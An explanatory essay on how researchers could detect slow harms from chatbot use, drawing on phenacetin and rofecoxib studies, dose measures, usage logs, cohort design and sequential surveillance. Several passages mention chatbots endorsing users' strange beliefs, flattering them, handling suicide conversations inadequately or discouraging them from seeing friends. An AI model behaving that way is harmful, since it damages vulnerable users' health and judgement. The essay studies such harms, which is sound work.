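Even a hundred careful reports of delusions in chatbot users would not prove that chatbots caused them. Some people develop delusions without AI, and a person with early psychosis may spend more time talking to a chatbot, so reverse causation is possible here too. The reports would still justify a proper study.

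## Measuring who was exposed, to what and how much

A study of delusions in chatbot users would have to start with the number of users. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. If one person in 5,000 developed delusions each year for reasons unrelated to AI, about 240,000 ChatGPT users would do so annually even if the chatbot were harmless. To tell whether ChatGPT added any cases, investigators would need to compare the rate among its users with the rate among similar people who hardly use chatbots.

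A database of reports is not enough to calculate either rate, as the FDA warns about its own database. Even a complete list of cases would give only the numerator of each rate.

The bottom half of the rate is often a number of *person-years*, the number of people multiplied by how long each used the product. A thousand people who use something for five years contribute 5,000 person-years, and so do 5,000 people who use it for one year. For an allergic rash, it makes little difference which group a researcher studies. But if a harm takes five years of use to appear, only the first group could contain any cases, and pooling the two groups would make the harm look rarer than it is. Researchers studying a slow harm therefore need to know each person's total exposure as well as the total for everyone.

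### How drug researchers count doses

Sales figures are the easiest to get, but packs and tablets are poor units because packs vary in size and tablets in strength. Researchers therefore convert sales into *defined daily doses*. WHO's *Defined Daily Dose (DDD)* explains this unit as the amount an average adult is likely to take per day, during ongoing treatment, for the drug's main use.

Suppose the defined daily dose of a drug is 20 mg, and a country of 5 million people buys 7.3 million 20 mg tablets in a year. That is 20,000 daily doses for each day of the year, or 4 per 1,000 inhabitants. If each user takes 20 mg a day, about 4 people in 1,000 are taking the drug on any given day.

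Many people take more or less than that, and WHO calls the result a rough estimate. Prescribed doses can differ four- or fivefold between countries, and the unit works badly for children. Prescription and pharmacy records are more informative because they can show how much doctors prescribed and for which illness.

Prescription records are no help with a drug that people buy over the counter, as most heavy users of phenacetin did. No doctor writes down the dose, and shops generally count packs without recording who bought them. Huskvarna's 109 powders per inhabitant in 1959 came to roughly 300 a day per 1,000 people. Sales would have been the same if 30% of the town had taken one powder a day or if 3% had taken ten. But someone taking one a day would need 11 years to reach a lifetime total of 2 kg of phenacetin, while someone taking ten would reach it in just over a year. Grimlund could see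 from the sales figures that the town was unusual, but he had to ask the workers to find out who the heavy users were.

Mixtures cause a further problem. The WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology's *Definition and general considerations* generally counts a combination product as one daily dose, however many active ingredients it contains. That makes sense for counting treatments, but the total would not show how many grams of phenacetin people had swallowed. The Basel doctors avoided this problem by counting each patient's tablets.

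### What counts as a dose of AI

Nobody has defined a standard unit of chatbot use comparable to a drug's daily dose. Parikh and colleagues suggest describing a person's use of AI along five dimensions: access, which tools they use, how intensively, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them. A single number could not capture all five, and the best number to use probably depends on the harm being studied.

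Time is the most obvious measure of exposure. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But a low average can hide heavy use. If 98 out of 100 teenagers used the chatbot for ten minutes a day and the other two used it for three hours, the average would be about 13 minutes. Over a year, those two would each spend nearly 1,100 hours on it, compared with about 60 for each of the others. If harm accumulates with use, we would expect to find it in the two heavy users, who barely affect the average. The average also excludes time teenagers spend on other companies' chatbots.

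Counting messages is even less useful for some purposes, because one message may ask for a synonym while another tells an AI agent to do a programming job that would have taken a person all day. A programmer who hands over three such jobs may be getting much less practice than a student who asks for fifty synonyms.

Some more specific measures might work better:

| Suspected harm | Possible measure of dose | Problem with counting hours |
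|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Time with AI that would otherwise have gone to other people | An hour of chatting may only replace an hour of television |
| Loss of a skill | Share of the relevant tasks the person still does without AI | The software may need only seconds per task |
| Delusions | Length of unbroken conversations, and how often the chatbot endorses strange beliefs | One very long night can disappear in a low monthly total |
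| More uniform writing | Share of what people read that comes from the same few models | Readers are exposed without using AI themselves |

These are guesses about how each harm might work, and studies would have to test them. Harm may not even always increase with dose. Parikh and colleagues think moderate use could be beneficial and extreme use harmful. If so, a study that compared only users with non-users might find no difference.

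Their fifth dimension is dependency. Kirk and colleagues treated growing dependency as a harm that chatbots might cause. A researcher who also counts it as part of the exposure will find that the most "exposed" people are doing badly, partly because dependency is included in the definition of exposure. It would be safer to record how much people use AI and measure dependency separately, as an outcome.

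### Exposure without use

Swedes were exposed to phenacetin only if they took headache powders, but people can be exposed to AI without choosing to use it. Parikh and colleagues describe this using a distinction from air pollution research. *Ambient exposure* to a pollutant is its concentration in the shared air, while *personal exposure* is what one individual takes in. For AI, personal exposure means choosing to use a system, for example by asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure comes from the systems around a person, such as software that ranks the news or decides the order in which an emergency department sees its patients.

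Ambient exposure makes non-users a poor comparison group for harms such as more uniform writing. Pollution researchers can compare a smoky city with a clean one, but a chatbot update may reach every city on the same day. Parikh and colleagues suggest comparing countries with different rules on AI, although these countries will also differ in other ways.

Asking individuals about ambient exposure is mostly pointless, because a patient does not know which program put her at the back of the queue, or even that a program was involved. The hospital knows, and its records could show which software it used and from what date. A list of which institutions use which systems, and since when, would be more useful than a survey of the public. Researchers could then compare hospitals that adopted the same software in different years.

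The two kinds of exposure overlap. For example, someone may choose to read health advice that an algorithm selected for their news feed. One person's use of AI can also change what other people see. Standard statistical methods assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, so a study of AI may need to record who is connected to whom.

### Company logs and surveys

Chatbot companies can measure personal exposure far better than drug makers could, because they can record each message and when the user sent it, while a pharmacy knows at best that a customer bought a packet. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sampled 0.1% of accounts opened from mid-October 2025 to the start of May 2026 and followed their activity to the end of May. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of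 task. A study that asked people about their use only in the first month would therefore underestimate their later exposure.

The published data have gaps that matter for slow harms. The analysis of new accounts excluded users under 18. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of usage statistics, leaves out organisations' accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both of which would help in studying lost skills at work. The statistics also rely on users to state their own age. Accounts don't correspond exactly to people, since a family may share one and a heavy user may have several. OpenAI says that the data are meant to give an overall picture and not to track individuals. This protects privacy but prevents outside researchers from linking a person's use to that person's health.

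A company's logs cover only people who use its product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on these logs to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Surveys can also reach non-users. In a nationally representative survey of 1,163 American adults that they analysed, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Education is also linked to health, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could make AI look healthier than it is. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* describes a similar survey by the Pew Research Center, which questioned 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025 and weighted the answers to represent that age group. OpenAI's logs could not have produced the headline figure,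 because they don't show how many teenagers never use a chatbot.

Surveys measure dose badly because people misjudge how much time they spend online. Suppose heavy users have a 2% risk of some harm and light users a 1% risk, with equal numbers of each. If the survey puts a fifth of each group in the wrong category, the apparent risks become 1.8% and 1.2%, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. That assumes the mistakes are random. If lonely people tend to exaggerate their use, the survey could show a link that does not exist.

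One easy improvement is to have people check their chat history before they answer. In the baseline survey in *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants are told to look over the past month of their chats and then estimate how many messages they send a day. But the top answer is "more than 20", so the survey can't distinguish someone who sends 25 messages a day from someone who sends 400. The longest option for regular use is "more than 2 years", so it also can't identify people who have used AI long enough to show a harm that takes five years to appear. It would be better still if participants agreed to share their usage logs. A survey that included non-users could supply the health data and a comparison group, and the logs could show how much each user was exposed. Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

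Logs can also show what people talk about, but with much less certainty than how often they talk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Software has to find these conversations, and because they are so rare, small detection errors can change the estimates a lot.

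Suppose 1,500 users in a million have such conversations, and the software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 users correctly and nearly 5,000 by mistake. If an update then lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4%, the number of flagged users would fall by about 16%, even though just as many users were having such conversations. A company can correct for this by having people check a sample of the flagged conversations. Even so, OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, which is a serious drawback for tracking a slow harm.

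### Estimating a rate from public data

Mengesha and colleagues used public figures to try to work out whether chatbots are becoming safer for people who talk to them about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that chatbots gave 2.4 million inadequate responses in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Because that increase alone would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous, the researchers also estimated how many such conversations took place, which they treat as the exposure.

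In January 2024, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users, of whom about 18%, or 25 million, were American. It received roughly three quarters of the web traffic to the main chatbots, so all chatbots together had about 34 million American users. Taking 0.15% of these gives about 50,000 relevant conversations a week. By December 2025 there were about 243 million American users, which gives about 365,000 conversations a week.

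Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of inadequate responses by multiplying each month's conversations by the share that ChatGPT's default model handled badly. Using OpenAI's published figures, they put this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
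| Inadequate responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Inadequate responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

So the number of inadequate responses rose by about two thirds while the rate fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The share of users with such conversations was 0.15% in every week of both years, although OpenAI published the figure only once, in October 2025.
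- The same 0.15% applies to every other chatbot. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so any error here grew.
- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week.
- Web traffic is a fair guide to how many people use each chatbot.
- Other chatbots respond as well or as badly as ChatGPT's default model. This includes services with invented characters, which are popular with teenagers.
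- Results from OpenAI's tests describe real conversations.

The rate does not depend on the 0.15%, which looks like the weakest figure. We multiply by it to get both the number of relevant conversations and the number of inadequate responses, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. If the true share in 2024 had been 0.10%, there would have been 2.7 million relevant conversations and 1.6 million inadequate responses, and the rate would still have been 60%. The totals would change a good deal, however, and the number of inadequate responses would have risen two and a half times between the years.

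The fall in the rate comes entirely from the last two assumptions. OpenAI chose test conversations that its models were likely to get wrong, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use, so the true rates were probably lower than 60% and 33%. A fall is more believable than those exact rates, because OpenAI also estimated that inadequate responses about self-harm fell by 65% in real use. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, which is only one of the chatbots in the estimate.

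Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. After allowing for error in the four totals, they put a weight of 59% on "mitigating", 32% on the data being too uncertain to classify and 10% on the problem escalating. They recommend giving no estimate when experts cannot agree on a range or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. Under that rule, most of the slow harms discussed so far would probably get no estimate.

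#### Why a rate per conversation can hide accumulation

The estimate also counts conversations, not people. Twelve million conversations in a year could be 12 million people having one each or about 230,000 people having one every week, and we can't tell which from the estimate. The difference may not matter much for a sudden harm, but the second possibility is far more worrying for a harm that builds up.

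The usual measure of safety, the rate per conversation, can improve while individuals fare worse. Suppose a woman had one such conversation in 2024, when 60% of responses were inadequate, and five in 2025, when 33% were. On average, she would have received 0.6 inadequate responses in the first year and about 1.7 in the second, nearly three times as many. Adequate responses might also harm her if talking to a chatbot every week meant she never spoke to anyone who could help her in person.

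Mengesha and colleagues could have used the method to ask how many Americans had such conversations in at least ten different weeks of the year. They had no public data to answer that question, because OpenAI publishes a weekly percentage but not how many of the same people are counted from one week to the next. OpenAI could calculate this from its own logs, since it already follows accounts over several months to see how their use grows.

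### One name, many versions

When the Basel doctors added up a patient's tablets, they could assume that each contained the same amount of phenacetin. A medicine has a fixed composition, and modern medicines have batch numbers that let investigators trace a bad batch. A chatbot, however, may change several times a year while keeping the same name.

OpenAI's own tests show how large these changes can be. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 77% of the time, and the October version, also called GPT-5, met them 91% of the time. For conversations that suggested emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. Someone who told a researcher they had used GPT-5 that autumn could have used either version. OpenAI had also begun to redirect sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the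 model a user selected was not always the one that answered.

The version is only part of what a user is exposed to. The company's hidden instructions, the user's settings and anything the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations all affect its replies. Parikh and colleagues point out that this breaks another assumption of standard methods, which is that everyone in the treated group receives the same treatment. After a year, two people with the same version may get quite different replies if one has told the chatbot to be blunt and the other has confided in it every night.

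Now suppose a harm takes five years of use to appear and the company replaces its model every six months. A person who develops the harm will have used ten versions. For the Basel patients, the total dose was simply the number of tablets multiplied by the 0.25 g of phenacetin in each. For the chatbot it would be something like

total dose = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + p₁₀h₁₀

where h is the number of hours the person spent with each version and p is how harmful an hour with that version is. Nobody knows any of the p values in advance. If only the fourth version was harmful, two people with 1,000 hours each could have very different doses, because one used the chatbot heavily during those six months and the other was hardly using it at all. A study that compared total hours would treat them as equally exposed and might miss the harm.

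Researchers do not yet know what about AI to suspect, much as doctors in 1950 did not know which painkiller ingredient to suspect, so they need records detailed enough to test explanations that nobody has thought of yet. The version of a chatbot people used may turn out to matter little. If chatbots make people lonelier mainly because asking them is more convenient than asking a friend, as some participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial suggested, then every version is about equally harmful and total hours would be a good measure. Painkiller mixtures also came under many brand names, and the brand hardly mattered once doctors suspected the ingredient they shared.

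### Version records and old models

A company could keep a useful record without storing anyone's conversations. For each day of use, it could store the model version, the version of the model's hidden instructions, whether memory was on, the number of minutes and messages, and a broad category of purpose. Five years of daily use would come to about 1,800 short lines per person. The record would still be sensitive, because it would show when someone was awake at night or turning to a chatbot for comfort. The company would also have to keep the definitions of the purpose categories fixed, or else keep a sample of conversations, with users' consent, to compare new definitions with old ones.

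Companies already do some of this for their own purposes. OpenAI compared the August and October releases of GPT-5, so it can evidently tell its versions apart by date. It also had clinicians rate the newer model against the older GPT-4o. But its public statistics break usage down by subscription plan, which OpenAI treats as a rough guide to the model people are using. An outside researcher could not use these statistics to work out how many hours anyone had spent with a given version.

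Keeping old models would let researchers test them again. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to keeping the *weights* of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds, and an intact copy does not degrade over the years as a stored tablet does. If a study in 2031 found that people who had used a particular model in 2026 were doing badly, investigators could run that model and measure how often it flattered users or discouraged them from seeing friends. They could use tests that did not exist in 2026.

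To reconstruct the product that people used, investigators would need the model's weights, the hidden instructions, the safety filters, the rules for redirecting conversations and software that can still run the model. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only how the chatbot responded, not how years of those responses affected the person reading them. To link the responses to their effects, investigators would need to know which versions that person used and when. A factory worker in Huskvarna who was willing to talk could at least estimate how many powders he took in a day, but few chatbot users could say which version they were talking to last spring. Unless the company records it at the time, that information will probably be lost.

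## Following users for years

A record of which chatbot version people used is useful only if someone also finds out what happened to them. A *cohort study* follows exposed and unexposed people and compares their outcomes, so it can reveal harms that no doctor or user would have thought to report. But such studies are slow. The best cohort study of phenacetin began about fifteen years after the Zurich doctors published their first cases, and it took another two decades to produce its last results.

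### The working women of Basel

In 1965 Ulrich Dubach, a doctor at the Basel clinic that Gsell directed, examined women in ten watch factories. Those with traces of phenacetin in their urine had more kidney and urinary problems than those without. But he had examined each woman only once, so he could not tell whether users were more likely to develop these problems later. *Project for a study on regular intake of analgesics in women* (Dubach, Baumeler and colleagues, 1971) set out a plan for a larger study to answer that question.

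From late 1967 the team approached women aged 30 to 49 at 88 firms in north-western Switzerland, and 7,311 of about 13,100 agreed to take part. Each gave one urine sample at work and posted two more from home. The laboratory tested the samples for paracetamol, the main substance the body turns phenacetin into. The 1,045 women who tested positive at least once gave three more samples, and 704 tested positive again. The team put 623 of these women in an exposed group. For comparison, they chose 621 women who had clean samples and said they took painkillers no more than once a week. They matched the groups by age and whether the women had children, and usually also by nationality, marital status and kind of work.

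The urine test solved the problem Grimlund had faced in Huskvarna, where many workers denied taking the powders. The letter inviting the Swiss women offered a check for kidney disease and diabetes but did not mention painkillers, so the women had no reason to hide their habit. However, this also meant that they had not agreed to the most important part of the study, the testing for painkillers.

The test was a fairly crude measure of exposure. A single sample missed about half of the people who had taken phenacetin in the previous day. If samples from the same person were independent, three of them would miss about one daily user in eight. The test could not show how many tablets a woman took or distinguish phenacetin from paracetamol taken as a separate drug. These errors probably made the two groups look more alike than they were, but a later analysis found that the first screening result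 did reflect what women took over the following decade.

The team also lost track of unusually few people. By 1970 it still had 1,209 of the original 1,258 women, including a special group of 14 who had clean samples but admitted regular use. It kept following women who changed employers. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of the Character.AI users they studied within a year.

#### What the examinations found

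The researchers examined the women six times between 1969 and 1978. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, rose above normal in 6.7% of the phenacetin users and 0.9% of the others. So about six extra women in every hundred users developed poor kidney function, a figure that could not be worked out from counts of patients and autopsies.

A simpler test gave an earlier warning. Healthy kidneys produce concentrated urine after a night without drinking, but 23% of the women who used the painkillers produced dilute urine at some point, compared with 7% of the other women. Kidneys tend to lose some of their ability to concentrate urine before they fail, so a study that measures this ability can find a difference sooner and with fewer people.

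Dubach, Rosner and Stürmer (1991), in *An epidemiologic study of abuse of analgesic drugs*, reported that 74 of the 623 users had died by 1987, compared with 27 of the 621 others. In *Epidemiologic study of analgesic abuse* (1991), they also compared 613 users with all 4,175 women whose first samples had shown no painkillers.

| Cause of death | Relative risk, matched groups (95% confidence interval) | Relative risk, larger comparison |
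|---|---|---|
| All causes | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 2.1 |
| Kidney or urinary disease | 16.1 (3.9 to 66.1) | 24.4 |
| Heart disease and stroke | 2.9 (1.5 to 5.5) | 4.5 |
| Cancer | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.3) | 1.9 |

The interval for kidney deaths is very wide because such deaths were rare, especially among the women who did not take phenacetin. The users in both comparisons came from the same screening, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

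The results for heart disease and cancer best show what a cohort study can add. Doctors had known for years that phenacetin damaged kidneys, because the lesion was so unusual. But a heart attack in a woman of 60 has nothing distinctive about it, and her doctor would probably not have blamed a headache powder. Researchers found the excess deaths only because they had counted the deaths in both groups.

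It is less certain that phenacetin caused all of these deaths. Women who take painkillers most days may be less healthy, or live differently, in ways that matching does not remove. The ratio of deaths was 2.7 before adjustment and 2.2 after the researchers had allowed for smoking, year of birth and length of follow-up, so part of the raw difference probably came from something other than the drug. However, the researchers also measured salicylates, the group of painkillers that includes aspirin, and found no increase in deaths among women who took them. If pain or poor health explained the excess, salicylate users should have shown some of it too. The result also counts against the view of Nanra and his colleagues that aspirin was the main poison in the Australian powders. (A little caution is in order here, since Bayer, which made aspirin, helped pay for the study and ran the salicylate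 tests in its own laboratory.)

The Basel study measured a harm that doctors already suspected. Without that suspicion, nobody would have known to test urine for phenacetin or to check creatinine every year or two. Most of the women were already taking the drug when the study began, so it could not show how long the damage took to develop after the first tablet. According to the protocol, it was impossible to recruit healthy young people and watch them gradually take up the habit.

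### Rofecoxib and the common heart attack

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are common without any drug, so detecting the harm required comparing rates.

An early trial had already found more heart trouble with a high dose of rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older painkiller. But naproxen might have protected the heart, so rofecoxib could still have been harmless. The decisive evidence came from a placebo-controlled trial designed mainly to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, in an Australian medical journal, calls this an unexpected source.

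Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe the APPROVe trial in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 people to take rofecoxib or a placebo every day for three years. A committee reviewed possible heart attacks, strokes and other clots without knowing who had taken the drug.

| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
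|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Patients with a confirmed event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Rofecoxib caused roughly one extra event for every 140 people who took it for a year. Merck ended the trial on 30 September 2004, two months early, and withdrew the drug worldwide. Because the trial assigned the drug at random, smoking and poor health could not easily explain the difference, though they might have in Basel.

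#### The evidence from patient records

David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health organisation in California. Their paper, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), covers patients who took common anti-inflammatory painkillers between 1999 and 2001. During 2.3 million person-years of follow-up, 8,143 of them had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease.

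The researchers then ran a *case-control study* within this cohort. Such a study compares the past exposure of people who have an outcome with that of people who do not. They matched each case with four other patients by age, sex and region, and compared which drugs they were taking. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high with rofecoxib as with celecoxib, a similar drug (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). At doses above 25 mg a day they were 3.58 times as high, although the interval was wide (1.27 to 10.11).

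Doctors prescribe both drugs for much the same complaints, so comparing them reduces confounding by indication. A comparison with people who took no painkillers would have mixed the effects of the drug with the effects of arthritis. Researchers studying AI could similarly compare lonely people who use two different companion apps, instead of comparing app users with everyone else, though they would then miss any harm that the two apps share.

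According to *Graham Vioxx study*, a trade report in The Tan Sheet, the researchers estimated that rofecoxib might have caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of heart disease. Even with a large number of patients, they could not properly test whether the risk depended on how long someone had taken the drug, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx*. A large database may be of little use for detecting slow harm if it mostly covers short-term users.

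#### When the risk began

Bresalier and colleagues originally reported that the two groups had similar event rates for 18 months and then diverged. If so, people who had taken the drug for less than 18 months could feel reassured. The claim of a delayed divergence rested partly on a test of whether rofecoxib multiplied the risk by a constant factor throughout the trial. The plan had been to use the logarithm of time in this test, which gives more weight to the early months, but the published analysis used ordinary time.

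The P value rose from 0.01 to 0.07 with the planned method, according to the correction quoted in Errors and Omissions' *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006). The journal deleted the statements about 18 months. Physician's First Watch (2006) reports that Merck stood by the original claim, while the journal's statistical consultant said that nobody could conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe. The cardiologist Steven Nissen argued that the curves generally separated within four to six months, according to HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study*.

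A P value of 0.07 does not show that the risk was constant either. Only 72 patients had confirmed events, which is too few to divide into early and late with much confidence. More people also stopped treatment early in the rofecoxib group (32%) than in the placebo group (25%), and 25 people stopped rofecoxib because of high blood pressure, compared with 7 on placebo. The analysis counted events only until 14 days after the last dose, so if the people most at risk tended to stop early, it would have missed their later heart attacks. A study of a chatbot's current users has the same weakness if people who feel worse delete their accounts.

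The researchers later tried to trace every participant for at least a year after treatment and reached 84% of them. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis, counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk changed little over time, and the data were consistent with an early increase in risk that lasted for a year after people stopped taking the drug. *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* described a separate trial in which even short treatment seemed to raise the risk.

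Rofecoxib probably caused harm early, but proving this took five years because heart attacks are common and most earlier studies were inconclusive. A late discovery of harm from an AI system would likewise not by itself show that the harm was slow to develop.

### How many people a study needs

The number of people a study needs depends mostly on how common the outcome is and how much the exposure changes it. Let p₁ be the risk in unexposed people and p₂ the risk in exposed people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, each group needs about

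n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Suppose a harm affects 1% of people a year without the exposure and 1.3% with it. Then

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0128) / 0.003² ≈ 19,800

A one-year study would need nearly 40,000 people in all, with about 198 expected cases in one group and 257 in the other. The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the risks, so the number of people needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller.

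| Yearly risk without exposure | Yearly risk with exposure | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 19,800 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 200,000 |

The first row helps explain why APPROVe could detect the harm by following 2,586 people for more than two years, since rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk. The formula also shows that a study can need fewer people if it looks for an early sign. At the rates found in Basel, it would need about 170 women in each group to detect the difference in creatinine, but about 75 to detect the difference in dilute urine, the earlier sign.

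If the extra risk is present from the start, a longer study needs fewer people. About 4,100 in each group, followed for five years, would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 1.3% a year. But if the harm is slow and the extra risk appears only in the sixth year of use, the first five years add nothing to the comparison, and the study needs 19,800 people in each group still taking part in year six. If 2% of participants left each year, roughly as in Basel, it would have to start with about 21,900 in each group. If 63% left each year, as in the study of Character.AI users, it would have to start with nearly 2.9 million in each group.

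People in the comparison group may also start using the product. If 30% of them started using a chatbot and then faced the same risk as the users, the gap in risk between the groups would shrink from 0.3 to 0.21 percentage points, and the study would need about 42,000 people in each group instead of 19,800. It would be much harder to find people who will avoid AI for the next five years than it was for Dubach's team to find thousands of women who took no phenacetin.

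### Watching health records as they accumulate

Few researchers can recruit 40,000 people, but insurers already hold records on many millions. After the rofecoxib affair, a 2007 law required the FDA to build a system that actively looks for drug risks instead of waiting for reports. The resulting system, Sentinel, includes one of the largest sets of insurance claims dedicated to safety surveillance, according to the Sentinel Initiative. Insurance claims can show when a patient collected a drug and when a hospital treated the patient for a heart attack, even if no doctor connected the two.

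Checking such records every month makes false alarms more likely. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for one harmless drug in twenty. If investigators test the growing data ten times at equal intervals and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. They need a stricter threshold that accounts for all the planned tests.

One method, the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, compares the number of cases so far, c, with the number expected if the drug were harmless, μ. Whenever c is larger than μ, the score in the method's simplest form is

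c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

For a single one-sided test, a score of about 1.35 would be enough for an alarm. If investigators plan to keep checking the data until they expect 100 cases, the threshold is about 3.95, which keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole period at 5%. Suppose the drug raises the risk by 30%. When 50 cases are expected and 65 have occurred, the score is 2.05, so an investigator who mistakenly used the single-test threshold would raise the alarm too early. When 100 are expected and 130 have occurred, the score is 4.11, which is above the correct threshold. With 10,000 users and a background rate of 1% a year, reaching that point would take about a year.

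*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested the method on old records from nine American health plans. The researchers chose five known harms and two drug-illness pairs with no known link. The method flagged four of the five harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and gave no false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which harms to look for, and two comparison pairs are too few to measure the false alarm rate.

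Sentinel's record is mixed. The FDA counts 784 completed analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 drug label changes and one withdrawal, among other decisions. But Healy (2025), in *Drug safety*, cites a 2015 review which found that Sentinel had not yet been the main source for identifying any new risk that led to a major regulatory action. He also argues that a database cannot find an effect it has no code for, such as a previously unknown effect of an antidepressant combined with other drugs. He accepts, however, that large databases can help with cancers and heart disease that appear decades after exposure.

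Slow harms are harder for these systems to detect than sudden ones. *Signal detection for recently approved products* tested a method that compares each patient's time on a drug with their time off it. The method found all the acute reactions in the main analysis but did less well with outcomes that developed slowly. We would expect this because the comparison works best when the risk rises soon after a person starts the drug and falls soon after they stop. American patients also often change insurers, so their records in a database may end before a harm that takes ten years to appear.

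The equivalent for AI would be to watch routine health or school records for changes among people who use particular systems. The sequential test would work just as well, but those records do not include AI use, which companies log without recording who becomes ill. Insurance claims would also miss most loneliness and nearly all loss of skill.

### Long-term studies of AI users

Parikh and colleagues outline a cohort study of whether long-term chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. Researchers would recruit people aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression, and measure their chatbot use for 12 months with questionnaires and automatic logs from their phones. They would then count new cases of depression, defined as either a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard depression questionnaire. They would also record each participant's earlier mental health,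 family income, social media use and friendships.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of adolescents become depressed in a year and heavy chatbot use raises this to 6%. By the formula above, the study would need about 8,200 heavy users and as many light users. Twelve months is also rather short for a harm that accumulates. But some participants recruited at 13 would not yet use chatbots, so the researchers could follow them from their first use, which the Basel team could not do.

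Mood and chatbot use may affect each other repeatedly, which complicates the analysis. A girl might feel low in March, talk to a chatbot more in April and feel worse in May. If researchers ignore her mood in March, they may blame the chatbot for a decline that had already begun. But if heavy use in February caused the low mood in March, adjusting for that mood removes part of the harm they want to measure.

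Parikh and colleagues recommend statistical methods made for this situation. One, the *marginal structural model*, gives extra weight to people whose chatbot use was unusual for someone with their history. In the weighted group, earlier mood no longer predicts later use, so researchers can compare different patterns of use more fairly. The method works only if they have measured everything important that influences both use and mood, so an unrecorded family crisis, for example, could bias the comparison.

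A policy change can sometimes replace part of this adjustment. If a company changes its safety filters or a country restricts companion apps for minors, exposure shifts for reasons that have little to do with any one teenager's mood. Parikh and colleagues suggest using such changes as natural experiments. A sudden change is better suited to measuring effects that appear within months, because many other things will also change over several years.

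In 2026 Parikh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet established long-term cohorts linking AI use to health outcomes. The year-long surveys of AI companion users are a start, but they relied mostly on self-reports.

#### Separate baselines for each age group

Williams and Scurrell propose monitoring AI systems against a separate baseline for each age group. Longer sessions might reflect healthy interest in adults but growing dependency in adolescents, and an average over all users could hide a change among adolescents. Suppose adolescents make up 5% of a chatbot's users, and sessions average 20 minutes in every age group. If adolescents' sessions alone double to 40 minutes, the overall average rises to 21 minutes.

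They suggest different measures for different ages, such as the ratio of time with AI to time with people for adolescents, and performance without AI for young adults learning a profession. They have not tested this proposal, and dividing users into groups increases the number of false alarms. Six age groups and ten measures would mean 60 comparisons each month. At the 5% level, about three of them would raise an alarm by chance even if nothing had changed, so such a scheme would need the same kind of error control as Sentinel.

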